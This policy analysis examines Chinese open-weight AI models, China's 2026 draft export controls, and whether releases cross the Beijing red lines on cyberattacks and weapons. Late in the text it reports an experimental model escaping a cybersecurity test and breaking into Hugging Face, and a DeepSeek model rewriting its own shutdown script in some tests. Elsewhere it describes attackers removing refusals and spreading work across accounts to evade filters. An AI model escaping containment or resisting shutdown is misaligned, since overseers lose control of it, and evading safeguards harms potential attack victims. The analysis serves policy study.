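The real detection rates are unknown, and 50% may be too high for closed developers. A user can disguise the purpose of a request, spread the work over several accounts or use stolen access. The developer also decides what to publish, so some of the cases it finds may never become public.

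This problem is smaller for hacking because victims can often detect an attack whatever model the attacker used. The model itself is usually harder to identify. Investigators could identify the one Vapor Panda used because the group left its controller exposed. A more careful group running DeepSeek on its own servers might leave no sign of which model it had used. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and they give only a minimum for how often people misuse Chinese models.

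## How the Chinese government has responded

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code. The proposal would still let Chinese companies publish the weights of their largest models, because officials would license those releases automatically. The government has economic and diplomatic reasons to want open releases to continue, and it does not appear to have blocked any release on safety grounds.

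### Replies to the US and UK tests

China's Foreign Ministry and embassies do not appear to have published a detailed reply to the US and UK assessments. The closest to one is a commentary of 22 October 2026, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account that the state broadcaster CCTV runs. The commentary defends open weights in general and does not dispute any of the test scores.

The commentary says the US believes AI is safe only while a few organisations control it. It responds that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so research institutes and governments elsewhere can do the testing too. It adds that outsiders who have the weights can reproduce a flaw and build safety tools cheaply.

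The foreign tests partly support this. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which is possible with a closed model only if the developer hands over the weights. But a test after publication can only warn people, and the commentary does not explain what should happen when a tester finds something dangerous.

The Chinese government also accuses the US of dividing the world into camps, citing a January 2025 US rule that would have controlled exports of advanced chips and some model weights by destination. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, suggests the rule was less threatening to open release than this accusation implies. The rule exempted published weights, and the US government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

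State media have reported Moonshot's safety work as part of its product news. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) mentions that Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability while improving its coding and 3D design.

### Why the government supports open weights

Officials most often present open AI as a way to help poorer countries. In its 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council promised to help the Global South strengthen its AI capabilities. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body with a similar aim.

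A government can adopt a downloadable model without waiting for a loan or a contract. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore built a model for its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that use Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".

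China also has less computing power than the US. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's, which put it two years behind. Open release partly makes up for this because developers around the world improve the models without using the original company's chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026 people had published over 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

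Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a model directly. A ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access.

These last two benefits don't require anyone outside China to have the weights. In principle, Beijing could restrict downloads of a model to Chinese organisations, though a widely shared file would probably leak. Winning users and influence abroad is harder without foreign downloads. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API", so the company has to be open to enter the US market.

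Some Chinese companies still see more profit in keeping models closed. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba offered Qwen 3 Max only through its own service.

### The October 2026 announcement

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48. The commerce ministry's official text (商务部, 2026) has two parts with different legal force.

- **A draft catalogue.** The ministries propose adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November.
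- **A registration duty.** Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register with the commerce ministry first. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it applies to exports that had already begun.

Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The announcement does not require them to wait for approval.

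The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, so the bans and licences are still proposals. The registration duty remains in force.

### The hacking tools in the draft

Of the 40 technologies, 14 would face a ban and 26 would require a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the choices in a Q&A from CCTV News (央视新闻), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

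The ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate or alter malicious code. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use this technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could endanger everyone if "non-state actors" obtained it. AI-assisted tools for discovering software flaws would need a licence rather than being banned, perhaps because defenders also need to find flaws.

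This draft is the closest the Chinese state has come to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, in which the scientists say that no AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. The draft would instead stop companies from exporting certain hacking technology, but they and the Chinese state could still develop and use it at home.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover general-purpose models. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, although Z.ai did not build it only for that. If officials counted such a model as malicious-code technology, no company could publish its weights, because licences are available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. If they counted only purpose-built tools, the ban would have little effect on open-weight models. The narrower reading fits better with the ministry's assurance that the great majority of AI technology will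 remain freely exportable.

Under either reading, ARTEX, the attack program behind several of the 2026 hacking campaigns, would be largely unaffected, because its developer published it before the announcement and the draft excludes technology that is already public.

### Which models would need a licence

Whether a model needs an export licence would depend partly on its training data. Chinese data law distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data". Companies could not export models trained on core data, and would need a licence to export those trained on important data, whatever the model's size.

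Other models would need a licence if they met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The conditions on training and size can give different answers for the same model. At six operations per token for each weight in use, a model that used all of its 2 trillion weights on every token would reach the limit after:

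10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 trillion tokens

But many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If the same model used 50 billion weights per token, it would need 40 times as much text, or about 330 trillion tokens. The condition on size would therefore cover some models that the condition on training misses.

The table applies the conditions to five models, using 荣's account for all but K3.1 Pro.

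| Model | Condition met | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Over 2 trillion weights | Outside the controls, already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion weights | Open version outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top-ten ranking, with 1.6 trillion weights | Outside the controls, already public |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion weights | Licence needed to transfer it abroad, because it is closed |
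| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion weights | Now public, but published after the announcement |

None of the three conditions measures how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek's small Flash models, which the attackers preferred for ARTEX, would probably meet none of them. A model can also drop out of the top ten without becoming less able to attack a hospital, and whether it is in the top ten depends on which ranking officials use.

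The draft has separate conditions for AI agents that come closer to measuring autonomy. One covers agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete the steps with a 90% success rate. If each step succeeds or fails independently and one failure ruins the task, an agent at that threshold would finish about 12% of 20-step tasks (0.9²⁰). So the draft would restrict agents well before they became reliable at long tasks, whether or not anyone could use them for attacks.

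### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

Releasing a restricted model openly would require an export licence, but the company would get it automatically. The commerce ministry's spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licences, and said companies could basically export as soon as they declared it. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin (财新网), interprets the draft the same way, with an exemption for models that companies have already published and automatic licences for future open releases.

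The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it leaves China:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | No control |
| A company publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| A company installs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| A company installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
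| Foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | No control |
| A company supplies a small version that runs on a user's device | No control |

A company would thus need an ordinary licence to install its model at one bank in Singapore, but only an automatic one to publish the same weights worldwide. This makes more sense if the aim is to stop one foreign company from getting exclusive use of Chinese technology while Chinese models continue to spread. Keeping a dangerous model from criminals would call for stricter control of publication than of a single installation.

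Based on the dates in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about seven weeks before the announcement, so the draft would not cover the model. The ministries did not mention it by name.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better test of the registration duty, because Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, while the duty was in force, and the model is 40% larger than the proposed limit. There appears to be no public information on whether Moonshot registered before publishing.

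Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that two other companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. It did not name the models. The whole process took each company at most six days. Registration gives the ministry advance notice of a release, but so far there is no sign that it has prevented one.

### Biological and chemical weapons

None of the AI technologies the ministry has described concerns knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. The AI part of the draft covers large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the misuse risks it names are about hacking.

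The biomedical part includes technology for working with disease-causing microbes. The ministry wants to ban its export to protect public health and biosecurity. The spokesperson did not mention the separate issue of an AI model's ability to explain virology. There is also no mention of chemical weapons. A company could apparently get an automatic licence for a model that outscored expert virologists, even though China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain such knowledge.

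Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed a rule that would fill this gap. According to Cheung and Wang, Huang's 2026 article calls for a list of models that nobody may open-source. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or could help find flaws in computer systems. The article is part of a project supported by China's National Social Science Fund.

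Huang's rule comes closer than any other Chinese proposal to applying the red lines to open weights. Like the Beijing statement, it needs thresholds. Nearly every strong coding model can find some software flaws, so applying the rule literally would end most of the open releases the government wants to encourage.

### Safety policy or protection of technology

The ministry's spokesperson cited the need to prevent loss of control and "improper diffusion", and to keep AI under human control. Chinese state media have also emphasised economic security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who see the update as necessary to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

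The Manus case supports the economic reading. The company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the deal. 荣 argues that the case helped shape the new controls and that China now puts "technology sovereignty" first. The duty to register a change to foreign ownership would apply to a sale like Manus's.

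The rest of the catalogue supports the same conclusion. It covers chip design and solar cell manufacturing, and the ministry promises to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for trade secrets, which lose their value when competitors catch up, but a model that can break into poorly defended networks remains dangerous to them after better models appear.

The hacking and microbe bans are harder to explain as trade policy alone. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes Zhao Qiuyan, an engineer at a state-linked research institute, who thinks the draft better balances innovation and security. Both readings are probably right, but about different items. But the draft does little to make open-weight models safer, because a company could publish even a restricted model almost immediately.

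### Whether Beijing will limit open release

The ministry has considered going further. In July 2026, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Overseas customers could still have used the models as a service.

The October draft is far milder. Yuyuan Tantian quotes lawyers who took part in the discussions as saying that the AI items changed over several months and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. This may explain why open release got an automatic licence.

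Chinese legal scholars have mostly argued for rules that become stricter as a model's capabilities rise. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file details with a regulator.
- Frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment before open release.
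- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that affects national security.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards such a system. The October draft has part of the structure, since it singles out frontier models, but an automatic licence does not allow for the security assessment that Chen wanted. The draft would, however, make it easy for the ministry to tighten control later. The ministry has promised to keep adjusting the catalogue, so it could require an ordinary licence for open releases without setting up a new system.

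Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may decide open-weight models are too dangerous to release openly as they approach the hacking and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos in Anthropic's exploit tests, but Beijing still proposed automatic licences two months later. Witzke may yet prove right, but that degree of hacking ability was evidently not enough to change the government's mind.

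Chinese officials may also think the models mainly endanger other countries. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models hardly threatens China, because few people have the computing power to run them at scale, and the US, which has enough, has stronger models anyway. The engineer's argument overlooks attackers who rent a model from a hosting company. But many victims of the ARTEX campaigns were outside China, so those attacks may have put little pressure on Beijing to act.

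Gradient Flow's summer analysis, *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, concluded that Chinese open models were not about to disappear but that users should stop counting on every future release being open. The October draft makes a sudden stop to open releases less likely, though companies may still close their best models for commercial reasons.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

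Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in the US in September. Before the second meeting, Hall called the spread of capable open-weight models a problem for both leaders, because American safety policy relies heavily on developers keeping control of their models.

China and the United States have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They do not appear to have agreed on testing models before their weights are released, or on a capability level above which developers should withhold the weights.

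The channel could still be useful if, for example, American investigators traced an attack to a Chinese model running on a Chinese company's servers. Chinese officials could then ask the company to cut off the attacker. If the attacker ran a private copy instead, officials could at most help identify that person.

The US government may also act alone. Cheung and Wang report that by July, American discussion had turned to banning open-weight models based on their country of origin or requiring labels that disclose it. Either measure would mainly affect law-abiding American users, since a criminal could download the same weights from another country.

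## Whether open release is compatible with the red lines

The Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks do not mention open weights, so a company can publish a weak model without breaking either. Conflict becomes possible only as models get stronger, and where it begins depends on what it means to break a line. There are three plausible readings:

- **Capability reading.** A model breaks the line if it can do the forbidden thing, whatever other models can do.
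- **Marginal reading.** A model breaks the line only if it adds substantially to what people can already do with other tools.
- **Procedural reading.** A developer falls short if it publishes weights, which it can't take back, without evidence of which side of the line the model is on.

The cyberattack line fits the capability reading best because it concerns what a system can do. The word "substantially" in the weapons line suggests the marginal reading. The procedural reading comes from the burden of proof that the Beijing signatories placed on developers.

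Under the capability reading, a model with the prohibited ability crosses the red line whether its weights are open or closed. Publication matters under the marginal reading because it determines who can use that ability. It matters most under the procedural reading, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights and so loses one chance to correct a mistake.

### A verdict for each reading

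The table tests the claim that at least one Chinese open-weight release has crossed the red line or, if the line is read as a procedural requirement, that its developer did not meet it.

| Reading | Line | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cyberattacks | Supported, for small and poorly defended networks | Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network |
| Capability | Weapons | Undecided | Chinese models outscore virologists on written tests, but no adequate trial shows what people can design with them |
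| Marginal | Cyberattacks | Undecided | Attackers use Chinese models and closed ones, and nobody has measured the difference |
| Marginal | Weapons | Undecided | Anthropic found no materially new risk from DeepSeek's R1-0528, but later models score higher |
| Procedural | Cyberattacks | Supported | Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without any hacking results |
| Procedural | Weapons | Supported | DeepSeek's published tests of R1 measured refusals, not help with weapons |

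The capability verdict on cyberattacks is based on a strict reading of the red line, under which an attack counts even if a person supplies the initial access and the victim is a small company. If the line covers only attacks on targets like banks and power grids, the verdict is undecided.

On the marginal reading, the evidence about cyberattacks is mixed. K3 got further through a full attack than earlier open-weight models had, so its release probably added to what attackers could do. But the attackers who used ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's small Flash models, which suggests that they were not limited by a lack of stronger open models.

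The procedural verdicts apply to particular releases, and by late 2026 some developers were handling hacking risks better. The US and UK governments had tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights, so evidence was available, and Moonshot's problem was what it showed. Moonshot then published a hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. There has been no similar progress on weapons.

A company may also have given its regulator evidence that nobody else has seen. The Venice signatories asked for proof to be given to domestic authorities, not to the public, so a confidential file could meet their request, though outsiders could not check it.

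### DeepSeek's rule for withholding weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy summary that, if the company followed it, would satisfy much of the procedural reading of the red lines. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

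| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, mitigations, tests without outside filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | No publication unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

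赵 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the model's overall ranking does not count. A model that is mediocre in general but leads the world in virology would therefore be in L3 for biology. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek uses the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab for the red-line analysis.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model online does not include approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek also promises to keep its safety testers independent of the teams that manage releases, and to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish.

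The policy has gaps. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin. Testing a model without outside filters still leaves its trained refusals in place. None of the published accounts mentions retraining the model to remove those refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so DeepSeek could underestimate the capabilities an attacker would get.

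It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and there appears to be no public explanation. Even if DeepSeek restores it, the policy is voluntary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### The case for open release

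Moonshot defends its releases partly by pointing out that they lag behind closed models, which gives well-prepared defenders time to fix flaws. The lag helps much more with software than with biology, because a company can fix a software flaw in days, whereas vaccines and drug stockpiles can take years. A lag of several months therefore does little to prepare anyone for a biological attack.

Another argument for open release is that defenders need open models. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts many open-weight models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a computer science PhD student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies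 give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Zhang's Tsinghua project doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one working exploit to get past a defender who has to guard every way in. Defenders also hesitate to run important systems with AI tools that still make mistakes, whereas an attacker loses little when a tool fails. Early polling of experts suggested that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

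A developer could help defenders by giving vetted organisations a closed model that refuses fewer requests. But Hugging Face could act quickly because it needed nobody's approval, and a small hospital abroad might never get an American company's approval. The incident is a good reason to give defenders capable models with few refusals, but a weaker reason to give everyone the same models.

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. DeepSeek makes this argument in its policy, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists open research and testing among the benefits. The paper also identifies 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks.

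However, an auditor can examine a model that the public cannot download. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of a version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which published its results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's outside filters and 12% with them. A developer could commission the same test for a model it never publishes. But the developer would then choose the auditor and might be able to keep the results private. A government institute with a legal right to test unreleased models would avoid both problems.

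Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. He told Hall that he doubts American restrictions would stop attackers elsewhere from getting comparable models, and asked what the alternative was. DeepSeek similarly argues that open weights make users less dependent on any single provider.

For most purposes, a model well below the red lines would meet this concern. A school or a bank does not need a model that can help design a pathogen to be independent of OpenAI. The argument is stronger for hacking, because a government or company with exclusive access to a powerful attack tool could use it against everyone else, and open weights would at least let potential victims study it. In biology, giving more people the means to make a weapon does not protect anyone from those who already have it.

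Some defenders of open release also want society to rely less on safeguards inside models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* names others who can stop harm, such as security companies that fix vulnerabilities and suppliers that control the materials for dangerous weapons. The British finding that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all recent AI-assisted attacks supports this view. But many organisations do not follow good practice, and a developer cannot limit an open release to those that do.

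### The case against open release

The most prominent Chinese critics of unconditional open release are Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed the London statement. The statement warns about irreversible releases and fragile safeguards but does not call for an end to open release. Other Chinese critics, including the legal scholars Huang Li and Chen Bing, have also asked for conditions. A paper linked to DeepSeek and Alibaba warned that exemptions for open-source AI in Chinese regulation could create risks, according to a summary on MEXC.

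A model can become more dangerous after publication. Foerster told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and act by itself. When better attack software appears, people can connect it to a model that a developer published months earlier. Supporters of open release can argue that irreversibility matters only if the model turns out to be dangerous, and that staged release should reveal this first, but a test before release would have to anticipate that software.

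The loss of monitoring already has consequences in another field. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material. It found that offenders prefer open models for making such images because they can run the models offline on their own devices, with little chance of detection. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, since image generators can run on a home computer and the largest language models cannot. Most people who want to use K3.1 Pro have to rent it from a company, which could monitor them. That monitoring would not cover people who run smaller models themselves, or a group with its own servers.

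Critics also point out that refusals are easy to remove. Thousands of altered models without safety training are already available on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* A developer therefore cannot justify a release by the model's refusal rate. This objection does not rule out a release if the developer has shown that the model stays below the red line even with its refusals removed, or if data filtering has kept dangerous knowledge out of the model, which is more feasible in biology than in hacking.

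*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position, in which developers would share capable models under suitable conditions and restrict them when there is a credible threat of misuse. The London signatories and DeepSeek's policy both fit this position. The main disagreement is therefore about who decides whether a threat is credible and what they compare the model with.

### How a series of permitted releases can cross a fixed line

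A release rule that compares a model with its rivals, such as Moonshot's, can permit a model that crosses a fixed red line.

Suppose a test measures hacking ability in points and the red line is at 100. The best closed model improves by 12 points every three months. A company publishes a model's weights only if the best closed model scored at least as high three months earlier.

| Months from start | Best closed model | Highest open release allowed | Over the red line? |
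|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 72 | No |
| 3 | 96 | 84 | No |
| 6 | 108 | 96 | No |
| 9 | 120 | 108 | Yes |

Every release follows the rule, including the last one, which crosses the red line. If the company waited six months instead of three, it would cross the line three months later. A rule based on lag can't prevent the crossing unless closed developers stop at the line themselves.

DeepSeek's tiers reduce this problem but do not remove it. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 90 and the best closed model 120. DeepSeek has a new model that scores 95, which is below the red line but in L2, so DeepSeek must analyse how close it is to the line. Then a rival with no such policy publishes an open-weight model that scores 108. DeepSeek's next model scores 104, which is over the line, but it falls into L1 because it is weaker than the rival's model. DeepSeek can publish it after a routine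 assessment, with less scrutiny than the model that scored 95.

A careful reviewer might still stop the release. 程 reports that DeepSeek's staff must record a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal contribution, and that the company will not release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. But the L1 tier does not require a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring one for every model above a fixed level, such as 90 points in this example, regardless of how rival models score.

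*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, which covers only the tools people had before modern AI (for instance, in 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which also includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the post-AI baseline, the model that scores 104 in the example above adds nothing, because the rival already scores 108. Measured against the pre-AI baseline, it adds 84 points if people with 2023 tools scored 20.

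Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that safety standards can also fall suddenly, when one careless company weakens its safeguards and the others follow. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A fixed line could also block the release of a model that scores 104 when one that scores 108 is already freely available, which may deprive researchers of a useful tool without stopping many attacks. This is the strongest argument for the marginal reading, but it depends on the second model giving attackers nothing new.

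### Whether attackers already have the same help

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for an extra model to add no misuse risk when an equally capable, less restricted one is available: attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two.

The recorded hacking campaigns suggest that attackers often know which models are available and can switch between them. The Zhuhai attacker, for example, had set up several families of Chinese models. Few people planning a biological attack leave such evidence, so it is hard to tell whether they know which model would help them most.

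The condition about using models together is more doubtful. Vapor Panda combined DeepSeek with a commercial model, presumably because each was better at something or cheaper to run. Suppose an attack has two stages, and each model succeeds 80% of the time at a different stage but only 20% of the time at the other. If the stages are independent, either model alone completes the attack 16% of the time, while using the better model for each stage raises that to 64%.

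- Either model alone: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%
- Each model used for the stage it does best: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

The models are equally capable overall, but publishing the second one quadruples the attacker's chance of success, which a comparison of average scores would not show.

Defenders of Chinese releases can also reply that American closed models made the abilities available first. This depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Claude's safeguards withstood simple attacks in Anthropic's tests, but FAR.AI got past those of xAI and Google, and some attackers use illegally resold access. An attacker will look for the least protected model that is good enough, so one company's strong safeguards do not show that the abilities were unavailable.

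Even an imperfect filter can make a long attack much harder. Suppose an attack takes 300 requests and the filter on a closed model catches 1% of them, independently of each other. If the developer closes the account after the first request it catches, the chance of finishing the attack is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

No developer can interrupt an attack that uses a private copy of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can, but this advantage shrinks if the attacker can continue from another account. The filter would catch about three requests on average, so the attacker would need about four accounts, and stolen ones might be cheap. The safeguard works well only if the developer also links the accounts or the attacker loses progress with each switch.

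So the reply is partly right about hacking. Some attackers could get similar help from closed models, but it was less reliable and easier to cut off. Most people also had no access to Mythos Preview at first.

The reply is also partly right about biology. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the Claude models answered about half of the dangerous questions, so anyone measuring R1-0528's marginal contribution should compare it with a model that answers about half.

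### Who could be inconsistent

Different people and organisations endorsed the red lines, published the models and wrote the rules, so it is inaccurate to say that "China" endorsed the red lines and then broke them.

The scientists who signed the Beijing statement are consistent as long as they do not control model releases. Yao, for example, can support the red lines while a company he does not run publishes a model that crosses one. Those who signed the London statement were in effect calling for current release practice to change.

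Z.ai's releases are the hardest to defend, because its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines and the company signed the Seoul commitments. It was more careful with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2, but its framework with Concordia AI appeared only after it had released both models. On the procedural reading, the release of GLM-5.2 conflicts with the red lines its chief executive signed. It conflicts with the Seoul commitments only if the risk was severe enough to require a threshold and Z.ai had either not set one or ignored it.

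Moonshot signed none of the red-line statements, so it can contradict only its own principle about the frontier of hacking ability. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro stays within that principle. DeepSeek has signed a vague promise to take appropriate safety measures when it publishes models, and its new policy makes that promise somewhat more specific. The next release will show whether DeepSeek publishes the statement of risks and reasons that the policy requires. If the policy is still in force, releasing a model without that statement would be inconsistent with it.

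The Chinese government never adopted the scientists' red lines, but it has competing aims. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes a July speech in which Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for "security and controllability". Chinese regulation of generative AI similarly gives development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Automatic licences for open releases favour openness for now, but they are hard to reconcile with controllability because nobody can control a model after publication. They do not break any government promise about red lines.

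### American open-weight models

The same readings apply to American companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best example because OpenAI published a detailed study of the risks. The table shows the same claim tested for gpt-oss.

| Reading | Cyberattacks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Contradicted | Undecided |
| Marginal | Undecided | Contradicted |
| Procedural | Contradicted | Contradicted |

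OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as possible, but it still performed worse than the company's closed model o3. At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular had publicly tested was failing its tests of multi-stage attacks, so gpt-oss very probably could not carry out a seriously damaging attack by itself. OpenAI's written tests on weapons, like those given to Chinese models, do not show what weapons people could design with gpt-oss.

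The marginal verdict on cyberattacks is undecided because gpt-oss may have added to existing capabilities. In CAISI's tests, it scored 14 points higher on Cybench and 6 points higher on CVE-Bench than R1-0528, which was already available when OpenAI published gpt-oss. The marginal verdict on weapons is based on OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, so it depends on including Chinese models in the baseline. If the baseline were the tools people had in 2023, the verdict would be undecided.

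The clearest difference between the releases of gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 is that OpenAI tested an altered version of its model before release and published the results, whereas Z.ai published nothing comparable. Chinese developers could also run such tests and publish the results, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

Newer American models need their own assessment. Whether Reflection AI's Beam is capable enough to cross the weapons red line is also undecided, since it did about as well as GLM-5.2 on tests about dangerous pathogens and users can remove its refusals. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a full network-attack test of Beam or Amazon's Ergo.

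Williams and colleagues found that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also referred to comparisons with competitors in safety policies in force in October 2025. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to act.

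A Chinese open-weight release could therefore give American companies a reason to weaken their safeguards, which would then strengthen the Chinese argument that the same help was already available. Developers in each country could cite the other's models as justification while the total risk rose, and neither group would have to show how close its own models were to a fixed line.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) urges the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that China does not dominate the field. Such models could win over ordinary users and give defenders a good alternative, but they would not stop an attacker from downloading GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro. If they were more capable than the Chinese models, they would also need to pass the same tests after tampering.
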